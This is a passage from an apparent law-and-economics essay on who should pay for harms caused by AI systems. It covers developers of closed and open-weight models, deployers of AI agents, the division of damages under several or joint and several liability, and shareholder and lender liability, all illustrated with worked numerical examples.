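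By contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects online platforms in the United States from liability for what their users post. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics does not justify such broad protection. They argue that many of the people who misuse platforms are judgment-proof, many of the victims are outsiders whom the platform has no commercial reason to protect, and automated monitoring now makes it feasible to catch more of the harm. The monitoring argument is especially strong for an AI company, whose own servers process every request. Spier and Van Loo add that economists who model platform liability have paid little attention to the worry that influences lawmakers most, that liability will discourage innovation.

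### When suppliers withdraw

Medical implants offer some evidence for that worry. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied it with a polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants also faced lawsuits. In January 1993 DuPont sent its customers a letter announcing a new supply policy, which it blamed on the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers (Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in the appendix to their study of the episode). Other suppliers withdrew too.

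In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patenting of implants other than jaw and breast implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers showed no significant decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or producing implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not weigh this against the injuries that might have been avoided because there were fewer new devices.

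AI developers also sell a general-purpose input to many industries, and Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers may react the same way. Residual liability would make small customers the least attractive. A payments firm with $1 million and no safeguards costs the developer $180,000 a year in expected shortfalls, while an equally careless firm with $10 million costs it nothing. If start-ups bring in little revenue, the developer may stop serving them in risky fields, or ask for proof of assets or insurance that many of them won't have.

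Still, the implant suppliers are not typical. Galasso and Luo report that the two earlier large studies linked higher liability to more research spending and patenting on average. They also found, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, that lawsuits appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. DuPont sold a raw material and left the testing to the implant makers. By contrast, a developer that hosts its own model can change the product and supervise its use, so it has more options besides withdrawal.

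Holding one party liable can also make another less careful. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo 2023, since published in the *International Economic Review*) models an online marketplace that decides how to share liability with its sellers. The marketplace chooses to bear none, because sharing liability would lead sellers to invest less in safety. A law that makes the marketplace liable may help or hurt consumers, and is less likely to help them if the sellers are judgment-proof. But the benefits increase if the marketplace can invest in screening out judgment-proof sellers, because the law encourages it to do so.

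The victims Zennyo studies are the marketplace's own customers, so his results are weaker evidence about harm to outsiders. They still give a reason to make the developer pay only what the user cannot. The payments firm has as much to lose as before if it must still hand over its $1 million before the developer pays anything. How to divide the damages when both are at fault is a separate question.

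Charging developers also raises the question of how far up the supply chain liability should go. Hay and Spier raise the case of Timothy McVeigh, who blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with fertilizer and diesel fuel in a rented truck, and ask whether the suppliers of all three should pay for the 168 deaths. Their model implies that a supplier is worth charging if it could have made its product safer, or if a higher price would have kept the product from people who do more harm than good. A company that makes chips for data centres can do little to prevent a particular fraud through either design or price.

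### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of the tools through which residual liability works. People can download the model without paying the developer or opening an account, so the developer can't raise their price or close their account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that one user can pass a version stripped of its safeguards on to many others. The developer can't take the model back, and a later correction helps only those who choose to install it.

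The developer can still decide whether to release the model and how safe to make it first. Suppose an open release would be worth $20 million to the developer, mostly through reputation and consulting work, and $500 million to the world as a whole. Misuse would cause $100 million of expected harm that no user could pay for. Spending $5 million to make the safeguards harder to remove would cut this to $70 million. The best course is to do this work and then release the model, which leaves the world $425 million better off.

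With no liability, the developer releases the model without hardening it. Under strict residual liability, releasing even the hardened model would cost the developer $75 million, far more than the $20 million it would gain, so it keeps the model closed and the world loses the whole benefit. Strict liability leads to a safer release only if the expected harm is small compared with the developer's gain. For example, if misuse would cause $15 million of harm and hardening cut this to $9 million, the developer would harden the model and release it.

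The benefits that don't reach the developer can be large. Tse and colleagues list safety research that requires direct access to a model's parameters, model versions for neglected languages, and the ability of hospitals and firms to keep sensitive data on their own premises. A developer that has to pay for the harm but can't charge for these benefits will release too little, so the objection about the gun shop is stronger here.

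Negligence handles the $100 million case better. If courts require only the extra work, the developer spends $5 million and releases the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) similarly proposes a safe harbour from liability for developers who follow good practice in testing, disclosure and release. A safe harbour would also reduce uncertainty about whether an open release is itself negligent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a developer can always apply stronger security to a closed model than to an open one. Without agreed standards, a victim could argue that any open release was negligent, and a jury might agree.

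But if a developer escapes liability by doing the required work, it has no reason to hold back a model that is still dangerous. Suppose misuse would cause $700 million of harm even after hardening. The developer would still release the model for its $20 million, and the world would be $205 million worse off. A safe harbour therefore needs a limit on which models qualify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release tied to testable safety criteria, with no release for a model that cannot meet them. Tse and colleagues would likewise set lower thresholds for concern before an open release, because the developer has few ways to intervene afterwards.

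Some of the controls missing from open-weight models return when a company runs the model for others. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest of these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A user who rents the computing power has an account and pays for it, so a host that faced residual liability could screen users much as the developer of a closed model could. A well-funded criminal group with its own machines would avoid this screening.

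That leaves cases like that of the attacker who did $50 million of damage to a hospital network and disappeared. To collect from the developer, the hospital would have to prove, without account records, which model he used. Deterring one developer may not have stopped him either, because he could have downloaded another company's model, which can be a close substitute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120b before an open release in August 2025 and found that it did only 1.2 percentage points worse than the company's frontier closed model on practical questions about biological risks. In the same tests, open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

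## Deployers, AI agents and the division of blame

A company usually has to pay when its delivery driver injures a pedestrian on the job, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another acting on its behalf. The pedestrian can sue the driver, the company or both, and collect from whichever has the money. A business that deploys an AI agent is in much the same position as the delivery company, except that the agent owns nothing and another company, the developer, trained it. The economics of employment therefore helps explain why deployers should pay, but it offers little guidance on how they should share the damages with developers.

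### Why employers answer for their workers

The bargaining argument also applies to employers and workers. As Sykes explained in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), if a worker could pay any judgment and could easily agree with the employer on who bears the cost, it would hardly matter which of them the law held liable.

Most drivers couldn't pay for a serious accident. Suppose a driver has $20,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 accident. If the law holds only him liable, his victims bear an expected loss of $4,800 a year, which is 1% of the $480,000 he can't pay. The driver and the company together save that amount. Like the injurer in Shavell's model, the driver takes too little care, and the company has no reason to make him take more.

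Once the company is liable too, it must count the whole $500,000 when it decides how to train its drivers and how many deliveries to make. Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, concluded that in the private sector, holding the enterprise liable produces more care than holding the individual liable. Kraakman's (1998) survey of this research, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, adds some practical reasons for holding the company liable. The company may know more about the risks than its workers do, and may judge their conduct better than a court could. Victims may also know that somebody in the company made a mistake but be unable to find out who. This will be a common problem when several AI agents pass work to one another.

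### When the employer cannot see the work

An employer that can cheaply observe how careful its workers are can tell them what to do and dismiss those who disobey. This works even with workers who have little money, because a small penalty is enough if it is certain to follow disobedience. An employer that sees only the accidents has to rely on bonuses for avoiding them and penalties for causing them, and it can't collect more in penalties than the worker has.

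According to Sykes, vicarious liability could backfire because a liable company may pay its drivers less, and a driver with less to lose takes less care. He thinks the effect is probably minimal, and that the benefits of making the company pay will usually outweigh it. A company that has to pay for accidents will make fewer deliveries. It may also hire drivers with more assets, or punish small accidents more severely than a court would, which gives drivers a reason to avoid accidents of every size.

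A more serious problem for AI is that monitoring a worker creates evidence. Kraakman reports work by Arlen, and by Chu and Qian, on companies that owe damages only if someone can show that an employee did wrong. Monitoring helps such a company prevent accidents, but also makes it more likely to lose in court when one happens. The log of an AI agent's actions is usually the best evidence about its failure, so a deployer that pays only if someone finds a careless step in the log has a reason to keep poor logs.

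Strict liability reduces this incentive, because the deployer owes the damages whatever the log contains. Another solution is to make monitoring a legal duty and penalize deployers that neglect it. Kraakman describes mixed rules that combine such a duty with some strict liability, so the company has a reason to monitor and also pays for the harm its business causes.

### Contractors without money

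Unlike an employer, someone who hires an independent contractor, such as an electrician, is usually not liable for the contractor's mistakes. There are exceptions, such as inherently dangerous work. American courts decide who counts as a contractor mainly by how much control the hirer has over the work. They also consider whether the worker has a distinct trade, supplies his own tools and is paid by the job, and whether the work needs special skill.

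Sykes finds some economic sense in these criteria, because a householder can't tell whether an electrician is being careful. But the list leaves out whether the contractor could pay for an accident. It also gives weight to the control the contract grants, so a company can escape liability by agreeing not to supervise work it could easily have supervised.

One of his examples is *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.*, a 1965 case in which a service station operator poured gasoline into a hot carburetor. The can caught fire, and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who was severely burned. He was the station's eleventh operator in less than seven years, had little or no insurance, and went bankrupt about eight months after the accident. The oil company owned the land, the building and the main equipment, had cut his rent to a dollar a month for a time, and had guaranteed his earnings for three months.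 The court nevertheless held that he was an independent contractor, partly because he set his own hours and hired his own staff, and the oil company paid nothing.

The case was not unusual, since courts treated the operator as a contractor in about two-thirds of the roughly 60 service station cases in one collection that Sykes cites. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that the exemption for contractors discourages companies from controlling work even when control is the best way to make it safe, and encourages them to hire judgment-proof contractors.

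AI makes it easier to hand risky work to a contractor that can't pay damages, because a firm needs no building and hardly any staff to run AI agents. A large lender that wanted to avoid liability for its AI debt-collection agents could hire a two-person firm to run them, and the firm could close after the first big lawsuit. A court that asked only who controlled the agents from day to day would not hold the lender liable. It would do better to ask whether the lender could have checked the firm's precautions, and whether the firm could have paid for a serious failure.

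### The AI agent as a worker with no assets

An AI agent is the extreme case of a worker who cannot pay damages. It has no savings to lose and no wages for a liable employer to cut, so Sykes's worry about lower pay does not apply. The deployer doesn't need to motivate the agent with bonuses, since it can change the agent's instructions, restrict its permissions, require approval for risky steps and read the log.

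Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so a company might escape liability it would have faced for an employee's work by giving that work to an AI agent. They propose objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of intent. They hold the people who design, deploy and use AI responsible, and regard the program as acting on those people's behalf, which puts the deployer in the position of an employer.

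Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, mention another reason to apply the employer's rule. If a company were liable for harm caused by its employees but not by its AI agents, it could reduce its liability by replacing employees with agents.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want the law to attribute an agent's conduct to people or companies without making the agent a legal person. But they would let courts treat the conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on a list of factors. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that an agent capable of pursuing ends in service of its goals has intentions in the sense that matters. The disagreement matters less to victims than it sounds, because each of these approaches would leave them a person or company to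 sue.

Ramakrishnan has stronger objections to vicarious liability itself. An employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. Suppose a user sends an AI agent to buy party supplies, and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Calling that fraud part of the job would stretch the doctrine a long way. The limit is also a bigger problem here than in human employment, because the victim of an employee's unrelated fraud can still sue the employee, while the agent's victim has nobody left to sue.

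A second objection is that vicarious liability often requires a court to decide whether the agent was negligent. Courts could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but this comparison stops being useful once most professionals rely on the same model. If nearly every doctor uses one system to diagnose a disease, its error rate will match theirs even if both are high. Courts would also find it hard to choose which humans or machines to compare with a general-purpose assistant that burns down a house.

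The rule could also lead developers to choose the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can reduce dangerous misuse either by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities. If it pays damages only when the model itself behaves carelessly, it has a reason to prefer the training, even if identity checks would prevent more harm. Ramakrishnan would ask instead whether the developer took reasonable care in testing, releasing and monitoring the model.

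That seems the better question for developers. For deployers, the difficulty of defining a negligent machine is a reason to use strict liability. Under that rule, the payments firm would owe the $10 million because its agent caused the loss, and the court would not have to decide how a reasonable agent makes payments.

Ramakrishnan grants that vicarious liability has an important advantage for victims who lose only money. US negligence law often gives such people no claim unless they had a special relationship with the careless party. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, accountants carelessly prepared a report for a client, and a lender who relied on it could not recover its losses from them in negligence. Strangers defrauded by an agent trying to keep its user's business profitable could face the same obstacle, and so could the payments firm's victims, who also lose only money. Vicarious liability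 would avoid the obstacle by treating the agent's fraud as the company's. Ramakrishnan would prefer to extend negligence law to cover economic or emotional injuries from a model's behaviour when that behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

### When control moves to the developer

The comparison with employment is weakest where the deployer understands little about the agent and can change little about it. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023), by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, considers how control is divided. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, summarizes this and related research as finding that developers can usually avoid harm at the lowest cost. The operator can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does. This suggests that developers should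 bear more of the liability. But the researchers worry that liability could slow innovation or the adoption of safer technology, and they are unsure by how much.

Greater autonomy weakens some kinds of control more than others. When an agent makes thousands of payments a day, nobody at the payments firm can check each one, and only the developer can correct a fault in the model's training. But the firm still decides whether to use the agent, which accounts it can reach and how much it may transfer in a day. If the developer alone were liable, the firm would have little reason to set a sensible limit. Greater autonomy is therefore a stronger reason to add the developer as a defendant than to release the deployer from liability.

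The developer's control also matters when the wrongdoer is a criminal user who works for nobody. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) considers when to charge someone who can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't certify false accounts. He sets out four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
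3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else he might go.
4. Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The swindler who took $400,000 from retired people and had $5,000 left meets the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how much such frauds hurt the developer's reputation, and they probably hurt it little if victims never learn which model he used. The fourth could plausibly be met when one account sends thousands of similar messages, but much less so for a single convincing email. The third is the hardest to meet, because a swindler whose account is closed can switch to an open-weight model. Gatekeeper liability therefore looks most useful where the hosted service is much better for the crime than any model he could run himself.

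### Dividing the damages

A court may find both the developer and the deployer at fault. Suppose the payments agent fails and costs outsiders $10 million. The developer had ignored a known flaw, and the deployer, a firm worth $1 million, had removed a limit on transfers. The court holds them equally to blame.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only the share that matches its fault. The developer pays $5 million, the firm pays the $1 million it has, and the victims collect $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can seek the whole sum from either defendant. They collect $10 million, at least $9 million of it from the developer.

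A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually bring a contribution claim to recover the excess from the other wrongdoer. If the firm were solvent, the developer could recover enough to reduce its cost to $5 million. But the firm had only $1 million, which is already gone, so the developer cannot collect the other $4 million.

Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, argues that several liability suits situations in which each defendant caused a separate injury. An AI agent's failure more often causes a single, indivisible loss, which makes the case for joint and several liability stronger. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies joint and several liability to businesses that are liable for the same damage.

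Some American states use a compromise that divides what a defendant can't pay among the other parties at fault, including the victim. Suppose the victims in the payments case had ignored a warning, and the court assigns 20% of the fault to them and 40% to each company. The victims are then entitled to $8 million. The firm owes $4 million but can pay only $1 million, which leaves $3 million to reallocate. The developer bears $2 million of this and the victims $1 million, because the developer has twice their share of the fault.

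| Rule, with victims 20% at fault | Developer pays | Firm pays | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Reallocation by fault | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Joint and several liability | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |

Nguyen and colleagues found that Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon have statutes that reallocate an uncollectible share in proportion to fault, with some exceptions. Other states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often 51%. In the original case, where the victims are blameless, a developer 50% at fault would pay $5 million under a 51% threshold. At 51% it would pay $9 million, because it would also be responsible for what the firm couldn't pay.

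Colorado's 2026 law replacing the state's AI Act covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. Nguyen and colleagues report that when someone sues over such a decision under the state's antidiscrimination law, the court assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of the fault.

A rule for dividing fault doesn't settle who bears an insolvent party's share. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $200,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on a small employer with $20,000 and 30% on the developer of its screening software. If each pays only its own share, the applicant collects $60,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the employer, and bears the other $120,000. Extending the rule to assign uncollectible shares to the remaining defendants would fix this, but it would make the developer pay for more than its own fault.

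### What each rule does to care

Joint and several liability is better for the victims in these examples, but it doesn't always lead to more care. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) summarize their earlier research on two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Each additional load adds more to the cost of an eventual leak than the previous load did.

If both firms can pay and the rule is negligence, joint and several liability gives them the right incentives. A firm that dumps too much while the other is careful pays for all the extra damage. Under several liability it pays only a fraction, because the court attributes the rest to the careful firm, which owes nothing. This difference depends on the court dividing the damage by how much each firm dumped. If the court divided it by fault instead, it would assign all of it to the careless firm.

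In work published in 1990, Kornhauser and Revesz examined what happens when one of two firms that dump waste has no assets. That firm dumps as much as it likes. Joint and several liability makes the other firm responsible for the entire damage, so it dumps less if it is rich enough to pay. If it isn't, it may become as careless as the first firm, which they call a domino effect. The second firm owes less under several liability, so it stays solvent and careful over a wider range of assets. Neither rule is always better, and they found the same under negligence.

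A simplified version of the payments case shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose the deployer has no assets, both companies are strictly liable, and each has a fixed half of the responsibility. The agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. For $40,000 a year, the developer can build in a transfer limit that halves the loss to $5 million.

Under several liability, a developer worth $6 million builds the limit because it cuts the developer's share of the loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, saving it $50,000 a year on average. Under joint and several liability, the developer would lose its whole $6 million without the limit and $5 million with it. The limit would then save it only $20,000 a year on average, so the developer leaves it out.

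For a developer with billions, the comparison reverses. The limit saves it $100,000 a year under joint and several liability, which equals the saving to society, but only $50,000 under several liability. If the limit cost $80,000 a year, the rich developer would build it only under joint and several liability. In this example, precautions that make failures rarer but no smaller avoid the domino effect, because they never save the developer less under joint and several liability than under several liability. The danger is therefore greatest for small developers and for precautions that limit damage.

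Even under joint and several liability, victims often bear part of the shortfall, because the developer pays for the firm only if the victims also win against the developer. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning against each, and the two outcomes are independent. If both defendants could pay $10 million, the victims would expect to collect $7.5 million. If the firm is worth only $1 million, they can expect $5.25 million, because in a quarter of cases they win only against the firm. On average, this firm pays $3.25 million less than a solvent one would. The victims bear $2.25 million of that difference and the developer bears $1 million.

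Kornhauser and Revesz found that once they allowed for settlements, victims could bear the whole shortfall across a wide range of defendants' asset levels. In AI cases, this makes proof as important as the choice between the two rules. A victim who can prove that the firm removed its transfer limit, but not what went wrong in the model, still collects only $1 million.

### How jurors divide the blame

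Juries in American trials usually set the percentages of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people might do this when an AI system seems to be at fault. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each person two of four stories about accidental harm. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice and convinced her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, an AI system deleted a company's files. The other two were about a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

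Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. The study's "deployer" could include the developer of the model, so the results don't show how jurors would divide blame between deployer and developer.

Of the 190 participants whose answers met the attention standard in both stories, 69, or 36%, put some blame on the AI system. When they had to reassign that blame, they often put part of it on someone other than the deployer. Participants had blamed the system in 97 answers, and they moved blame to the victim in 23 of these, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share rose in proportion. Beyond that, the victim or the user received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers.

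The shift can cost the victim a lot of money. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer had absorbed the system's share, its fault would have risen to 55%. The participant instead lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the injury were $100,000, liability were several and the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 instead of $55,000. Joint and several liability would raise the $30,000 to $75,000, but the victim would still lose the 25% that the participant assigned to him.

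In the last stage, the researchers told two-thirds of participants about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that makes a deployer responsible for everything once its fault reaches 51%. A calculator showed how each answer would affect the payments. Such a rule could make innocent companies pay if jurors changed their findings to reach the threshold. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without one. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

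From this, Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but keep joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. The evidence that blame shifts to victims and users supports the proposal better than the evidence on thresholds. The estimated effect of the 51% rule was 6.8 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to almost 15. Participants also decided alone and were told nothing about who could pay, whereas real jurors deliberate and may guess that an AI company is rich.

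### Promises between developer and deployer

Developers and deployers can also divide the cost by contract. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other, often up to a cap. If both companies are solvent, the clause can put the cost on whichever can reduce the risk more cheaply, regardless of the shares a court assigns. But it binds only the companies that signed it, so victims keep whatever claims they had.

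An indemnity from a judgment-proof company is worth no more than the company can pay. If the payments firm promises to cover all the developer's losses, and joint and several liability applies, the developer still ends up paying $9 million. Sykes notes that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from their workers, because the lawsuit often costs more than it would bring in.

Under several liability, the same promise can hurt the victims. The developer pays them its $5 million share and then claims $5 million from the firm under the indemnity. The victims also have a $5 million claim against the firm. If the two claims rank equally in bankruptcy, the developer and the victims split the firm's $1 million, and the victims end up with $5.5 million instead of $6 million.

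It could help if the developer instead promised to cover the firm's share, because the developer would supply the money the firm lacks. But a cap may make that promise almost meaningless. If the firm pays $60,000 a year for the agent and the developer caps its promise at a year's fees, the promise covers only 1.2% of the firm's $5 million share. The firm also has little reason to pay for a higher cap, just as it has little reason to buy insurance.

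## Reaching parent companies, shareholders and lenders

The payments firm has only $1 million, but its owners may have far more. It could be a bank's subsidiary, or a start-up whose founders have already taken out large dividends. Limited liability protects a parent company just as it protects an individual shareholder. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, concludes that tort liability is optional for owners because they also choose how much money to leave in the company.

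### How companies shield their assets

LoPucki had already described the main methods of avoiding liability in *The Death of Liability* (1996). One is to borrow against everything the company owns. Suppose its only asset is worth $100,000 and carries an $80,000 mortgage, and an accident victim wins $400,000. The lender takes its $80,000 first and the victim gets $20,000, or 5% of the award. If the company had borrowed the full $100,000 and paid the cash to its owners, the victim would get nothing. If a victim forces a sale, a new company with the same owners may also buy the assets cheaply and continue the business without the debt.

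Another method is to keep the valuable property in a different company from the one that might injure people. The operating company can then lease its building, equipment or patents from an affiliate, and its victims can't seize them because they belong to the affiliate.

Owners can also pay out the profits before anyone sues. Courts can reverse some transfers that cheat creditors, but LoPucki found that they rarely do. Shareholders commonly remain liable for three to five years after a company dissolves (Hansmann and Kraakman, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, 1991), which does not help someone whose injury appears later.

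New York's taxi owners combined several of these methods. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that taxi and livery accidents in the city rose 41% in the 1990s, and that many victims couldn't collect what courts awarded them. A taxi licence, or medallion, was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against it that little of its value was left for victims to collect. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

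A court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a company's owners pay its debts. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), where a taxi business had split its cabs among separate corporations, the court held that the corporations' lack of money was not enough by itself to justify doing so. LoPucki reports that this is still the general position in the United States.

LoPucki predicted in 1996 that computers would make these arrangements so cheap that liability would die out. In *Corporate judgment proofing*, White disputed the claim that the arrangements were spreading. LoPucki's evidence was strongest for small businesses: the share of bankruptcy liquidations that paid unsecured creditors anything fell from 20% in 1976 to 5% in 1991–92. But he acknowledged that lenders rarely demanded security from large, creditworthy companies, and that subsidiaries alone rarely made a company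 completely judgment-proof. Large companies still pay large judgments thirty years later, so his prediction was too pessimistic.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs that large companies were moving dangerous work into small ones. They studied industries where workers might fall ill years after exposure, which gives a company time to restructure before claims arrive. They compared the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies' efforts to avoid liability.

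That figure is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study doesn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries rather than independent companies. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution releases under different states' liability laws. It finds that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but that their number has not necessarily grown.

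Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, had a better test. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts used to hold a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where courts already followed a narrow rule.

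Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer improvements to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

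### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever a company can't pay its tort victims, in proportion to their holdings. The large developer worth $100 billion, whose faulty model causes $300 billion of losses, would still owe $200 billion after paying out everything it had. Someone who held 1% of its shares would owe $2 billion of that. A person with $1,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $2,000.

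Joint and several liability would be much harsher than the proportional rule, because one small investor could owe the entire $200 billion. Investors would also have to worry about how rich their fellow shareholders were. The proportional rule would remove that worry, so investors could still spread their money across many companies. A small shareholder can't make a model safer, but investors would pay less for shares in a careless developer, which would make it harder for that company to raise money.

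The main objections are practical. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that jurisdictional rules would block a state that tried this alone, and that collecting small sums from many thousands of people could cost more than it raised. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors courts couldn't reach, such as residents of countries that refuse to enforce the judgments. Companies could also replace ordinary shares with convertible bonds and similar securities that carry no liability.

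Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, replied that courts could treat such securities as shares when a company used them to escape liability. Congress could send all claims from one disaster to a single court and make shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collecting from them. To deal with foreign investors, they suggested that US courts should be able to reach at least 60% of a company's shareholders in risky industries, unless the company buys a lot of insurance. They admitted that the 60% was arbitrary.

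These answers are plausible, but they turn a simple principle into a large body of regulation. LoPucki's 2026 proposal, which builds on earlier work by Nina Mendelson, is easier to enforce. Congress would impose unlimited liability only on those who control a company. Victims could usually sue once instead of thousands of times, and anyone who left such a judgment unpaid could not do business in the United States. Controllers can also influence safety, which most shareholders can't. But a large developer may have no controlling owner, and then nobody would cover the damages the company can't pay.

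Defenders of limited liability say it attracts capital. LoPucki replies that it does so only to the extent that investors escape paying for harm. This reply is a good one for a payments agent that costs society more than it earns. It is weaker for a model whose benefits go mostly to people who never pay the developer, because investors would have to pay for the harm without receiving most of the benefits.

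### Why charging the lender can backfire

Making lenders pay for harm a company causes can make its owner less careful, as Che and Spier's taxi example shows. The argument for making them pay is that they have money and can refuse to finance a careless company.

An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value, and the business earns $200. There is a 20% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. The owner can cut this chance to 10% with extra effort, which is as bad for him as losing $18. The effort is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected harm, but the lender can't see whether he makes it.

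If the loan is secured, the lender gets its $300 back even after an accident, so it charges no interest in this simplified example. The owner has $200 to lose, and cutting the risk of an accident by ten percentage points saves him $20 on average, so he makes the effort.

Suppose the lender must pay whatever the business can't. After an accident, the victims take the medallion and the earnings, and the lender owes them the other $500. To break even, it has to collect more when there is no accident. Even if it expects the owner to be careful, it must charge $389, which leaves him $111 to lose. Being careful would save him $11.10 and cost him $18, so he isn't careful.

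| Arrangement | Owner repays if no accident | Owner has at stake | Value to him of the $18 effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan of $300 | $300 | $200 | $20.00 |
| Victims paid before the lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 |
| Lender liable for the shortfall | $389 | $111 | $11.10 |
| Secured loan of $500, with $200 paid out to the owner | $500 | $0 | $0 |

The second and third rows are for a careful owner. But he won't be careful, so a liable lender would have to charge $500, leaving him nothing to lose. That charge does at least discourage the business when it isn't worth running. Without the effort, its $200 of earnings only just cover the $200 of expected harm.

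Pitchford first drew attention to this effect in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). In his model, making lenders liable can increase the number of accidents, and partial liability works better than full liability or none. Shavell describes the same problem with insurance, where an owner who has already paid the premium has less left to lose.

The result depends on what the lender can see and do. Che and Spier note that when Lewis and Sappington gave lenders more ways to control the borrower, some of Pitchford's main results no longer held. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that Pitchford took the owner's wealth as given, when a liable lender might look for a richer owner. In their own model, full liability works well if the bank can observe both the firm's profits and its precautions. If the bank can't observe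 the precautions, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects and still produces too little care. Partial liability does better, but the amount needed to make the firm careful may be so high that the bank refuses to lend. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, a later version of their model, reaches the same conclusion.

Che and Spier prefer to limit how much secured debt can rank ahead of victims. In the example, the owner could borrow $300 on secured terms for the medallion, but any further loan would rank behind the victims' claims. He would then keep his $200 at stake and make the effort. The limit is hard to set because legislators would have to know how much each kind of business needs to borrow.

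### What lenders did when the rules changed

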